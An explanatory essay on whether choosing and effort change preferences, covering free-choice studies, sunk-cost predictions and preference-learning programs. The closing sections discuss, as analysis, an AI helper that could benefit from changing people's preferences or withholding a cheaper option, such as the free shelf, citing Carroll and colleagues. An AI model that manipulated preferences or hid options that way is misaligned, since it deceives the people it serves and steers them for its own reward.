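Across all 100 people, A is still two places above B on average (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2), so the prints haven't moved apart. But the average spread is 1.5 places (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5). The spread is positive because the researcher counts movement towards whichever print each person chose, and that choice shows which way the person's first ranking was off.

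Many studies included a control group that ranked the items twice without choosing between them. This didn't solve the problem, because researchers usually left out people who chose the item they had ranked lower. They couldn't leave out the equivalent people from the control group because they didn't know what those people would have chosen.

Chen and Risen solved this by having the control group make the same choice after the second ranking. The choice then reveals just as much about each person, but it can't have caused the changes in the ranking. They tried this with students, who ranked 15 art prints and chose between the ones they had placed seventh and ninth.

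| Experiment | Participants | Spread when the choice came before the second ranking | Spread when the choice came after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second | 100 | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, most of the spread appeared before anyone had made the choice, and the two groups didn't differ significantly. Chen and Risen point out that the traditional analysis of the same data would have found a significant effect of choosing. In the second experiment, people knew they would get the print they chose, which should produce more dissonance. Choosing first added one place to the spread, a difference just short of statistical significance.

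The same mistake can affect simpler studies. In 2007, Egan, Santos and Bloom had four-year-olds choose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third. Only 37 per cent picked the rejected one, well below the 50 per cent the researchers expected if choosing had no effect. But suppose each child had a slight order of preference among the stickers A, B and C. A child who chooses A over B probably has the order ABC, ACB or CAB, and in two of these three C comes before B. About a third of the children should then pick B, even if the first choice changed nothing.

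Later research has qualified this criticism, but the control is still needed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's theorem is wrong as stated, although part of it can be saved. This doesn't change the experimental finding that people's rankings spread before they had chosen. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the problem, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no sign that researchers had held back weak results. So choosing does seem to change preferences, although the older studies couldn't establish it.

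Another way to avoid the problem is to make the choice independent of people's existing preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people rated holiday destinations before and after a blind choice, and their ratings still shifted. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, used lotteries for real money. People first chose between a lottery and an alternative that was, at random, obviously better or obviously worse, so chance determined whether they took the lottery. When they later chose between that lottery and a new one, with neither obviously better, those who had taken it before picked it about as often as those who had rejected it. Since the first choice involved no real trade-off, it may not have caused dissonance, so the result doesn't contradict Enisman and colleagues.

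Studies of effort need to consider who agreed to do the work. Chen and Risen point out that if a quarter of the women in the initiation experiment had refused the severe test, the high ratings from the rest would have been weak evidence of its effect. The same kind of selection may explain why mice in the waiting tasks seemed to honour sunk costs.

A study of voluntary effort could borrow Chen and Risen's control. The experimenter would ask for volunteers to build a shelf, let a random half build it, and ask all of them to price the finished shelf. The volunteers who didn't get to build should be as keen on shelves as those who did, so any difference in price would come from the building.

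### Whether people allow for added value

People might already allow for added value when they judge others. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* (Howard, Sehl and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this idea in two preregistered experiments with American adults. In the first, 90 people read about a character called Pax, who had collected two identical-looking rocks but could keep only one. One rock had been easy to get and the other hard. Participants predicted which rock Pax would keep if Pax were an adult, a six-year-old, a baby, an elephant, a raccoon, a chicken or a robot.

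People expected the adult to favour the hard-to-get rock more than any other character. They also expected the child and the robot to favour it, but not the baby or the animals. Their predictions correlated with whether they thought each character could see an action as wasteful (0.46 on average) or regrettable (0.44), and less strongly with whether they thought it could feel frustrated (0.32). Regret can't be essential to these predictions, because people expected the robot to keep the hard-to-get rock while strongly denying that it could regret anything.

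The second experiment, with 220 people, tested whether these predictions were really about sunk costs. Half the participants read that Pax had only seen the rocks and still had to fetch one. These participants thought babies and chickens would be more likely than adults to choose the easy one, so they didn't simply believe that adults care more about all costs. Among those who read that Pax already had both rocks, waste again had the strongest link with the predictions, at 0.48, but this time people didn't expect the robot to honour sunk costs.

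These findings suggest that adults don't treat effort only as a cost that people try to avoid. But the experiments tested predictions from known effort, whereas an observer has to infer preferences from behaviour. Someone who predicts that Pax will keep the hard-to-get rock might still see a stranger keep one and conclude that the stranger had always liked it better. Pax could also keep the rock to avoid waste without liking it more.

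Howard and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, so a belief that someone hates waste may not cause the predictions. When they showed different characters to different people, the results changed, partly because of problems with the method. People's expectations can also be wrong. Participants mostly thought a six-year-old would honour sunk costs, but in similar studies, children of about that age didn't expect sunk costs to influence anyone's choice.

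### Programs that allow for human error

Researchers have also tried to make programs allow for how people depart from ideal choices. An early approach was to build in particular errors. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this for false beliefs and impatience in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. In their model of impatience, a reward that is d steps away counts for only 1 / (1 + k × d) of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. If each step is a day and k is 1, 100 dollars today beats 110 dollars tomorrow, which counts as only 55. But 110 dollars in 31 days, which counts as 3.44, beats 100 dollars in 30 days, which counts as 3.23.

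They applied this to a simulated diner who prefers a vegetarian café, but whose shortest route there passes a doughnut shop. A diner who doesn't foresee the temptation takes that route and ends up eating doughnuts. One who does foresee it walks further to avoid the shop. An observer who treats effort as a sign of desire would conclude that this second diner likes the café more, when the diner took the longer route to avoid giving in to temptation.

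When the diner had eaten at the doughnut shop twice and the café once, the program gave a 59 per cent probability that they preferred the café. A version that ignored impatience inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent said the café. The researchers take this as support for the model, but with so few people, 54 per cent is hard to distinguish from an even split.

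Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to have a program learn people's errors from their behaviour. They simulated people who moved around a grid to reach rewards, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or impatient. A neural network learned how these people planned, and the program used it to infer what they wanted. The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would obtain for them by acting on these inferences.

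| What the program assumed or learned | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| People always choose the best option | 67% |
| People follow the noisy choice rule | 80% |
| It learned how they plan, starting from the assumption that they plan well | 86% |
| It learned how they plan from tasks where it already knew the rewards | 90% |
| It learned how they plan and what they want together, without any such help | 3% |

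The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without an assumption about how good people are at getting what they want, the program learned almost nothing useful about their goals, but as in the shelf example, it could still predict their behaviour. It was the most accurate of these versions, correctly predicting 72 per cent of the moves that simulated perfect planners made in new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from good planning.

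Learning people's errors also meant losing some reward. When the simulated person planned perfectly, a program that calculated plans exactly obtained 98 per cent of the reward, but the learned networks obtained only about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the errors. That conclusion may have been specific to 2019, because better networks could reduce the loss, though they wouldn't remove the need for an assumption.

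Neither program could have represented added value. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the reward depended on where people were in the grid but not on what they did, so nobody could enjoy the walking itself. Evans and colleagues allowed rewards to depend on actions, but the diner's underlying preferences stayed the same no matter how far they had walked. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* relax some of these assumptions, but neither models value that grows with effort.

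### What a model of added value would need

Such a model would have to keep track of the effort that has gone into each object, and not only of what the person ends up with. Putting together the formulas from earlier sections, a builder with r units of work left would continue if

p × V × (1 + w × E) − (c − s) × r ≥ −L

Here E is the total effort put into the shelf by the end, c and s are the toil and satisfaction in each unit of work, and L is how unpleasant it would be to write off the work already done. An observer who treats effort only as a cost assumes that w, s and L are all zero.

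Decisions about whether to continue depend on all of these, so the observer needs other evidence to separate them. The Friday price of a delivered shelf gives V. On Monday, the builder can bid on the shelf they made and on an identical one, owning neither yet. The difference between the two bids gives V × w × E. The cash they want for an extra unit of work gives c − s − V × w, which is 0.8 in the shelf example. Since V × w is 0.2, c − s must be 1. To test whether L matters, the observer could offer to have someone else finish the shelf for free. A builder who was continuing only to avoid waste should accept, while one who enjoys the work may refuse.

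The model also has to include whether the builder foresees the added value. A single w per person is probably too simple, because the curves in Marcowski and colleagues' study varied so much. Still, prices from before the work could play the same role for such a model as the tasks with known rewards did for Shah and colleagues' program.

### Which valuation to serve

Suppose the observer has measured everything correctly. The shelf was worth 80 dollars to the builder on Friday and is worth 160 on Monday, after ten hours of work that the builder disliked as much as losing 60 dollars. A helper who wants what is best for the builder still has to decide which figure to use.

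One reason to use Friday's valuation is that nobody can raise it by making the builder work. Suppose the helper could have had a finished shelf delivered for free on Friday. By Friday's valuation, delivery is worth 80 dollars to the builder, and building is worth 80 − 60 = 20. By Monday's, building is worth 160 − 60 = 100, so a helper who uses Monday's valuation would not mention the free shelf and would let the builder do the work. Similarly, a club could defend a cruel initiation by pointing out how highly its members rate the club afterwards.

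On the other hand, the builder has the shelf on Monday and could lose it then. A helper who went by Friday's figure would sell it to the neighbour for 150 dollars and think they had done the builder a favour. The later valuation can also be better informed, since the builder now knows the shelf and, having made it, may use it with more confidence. Few people would want others to judge their career by what they wanted before they had put any work into it.

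Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) examine this kind of choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They show that designers who assume people's preferences never change may unintentionally reward an AI system for changing them in ways people don't want. They compare eight standards for what a system should pursue when preferences change, including the preferences a person starts with and the ones they end up with. They find that each standard either risks encouraging unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. Going by Monday's valuation risks unwanted influence, as the free shelf shows. Going by Friday's makes the system too cautious, because it could stop a teacher from setting hard work that a student would later be glad to have done.

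The helper could use Friday's valuation to decide whether the builder should do the work, and Monday's to decide what happens to the shelf. This seems sensible when the shelf is either not started or finished. It helps less on Saturday evening, when the builder has become somewhat attached to a half-built shelf and asks whether to go on. The helper could also let the builder decide which valuation counts, but a builder who on Friday would have called it silly to get sentimental about a shelf may disagree on Monday.
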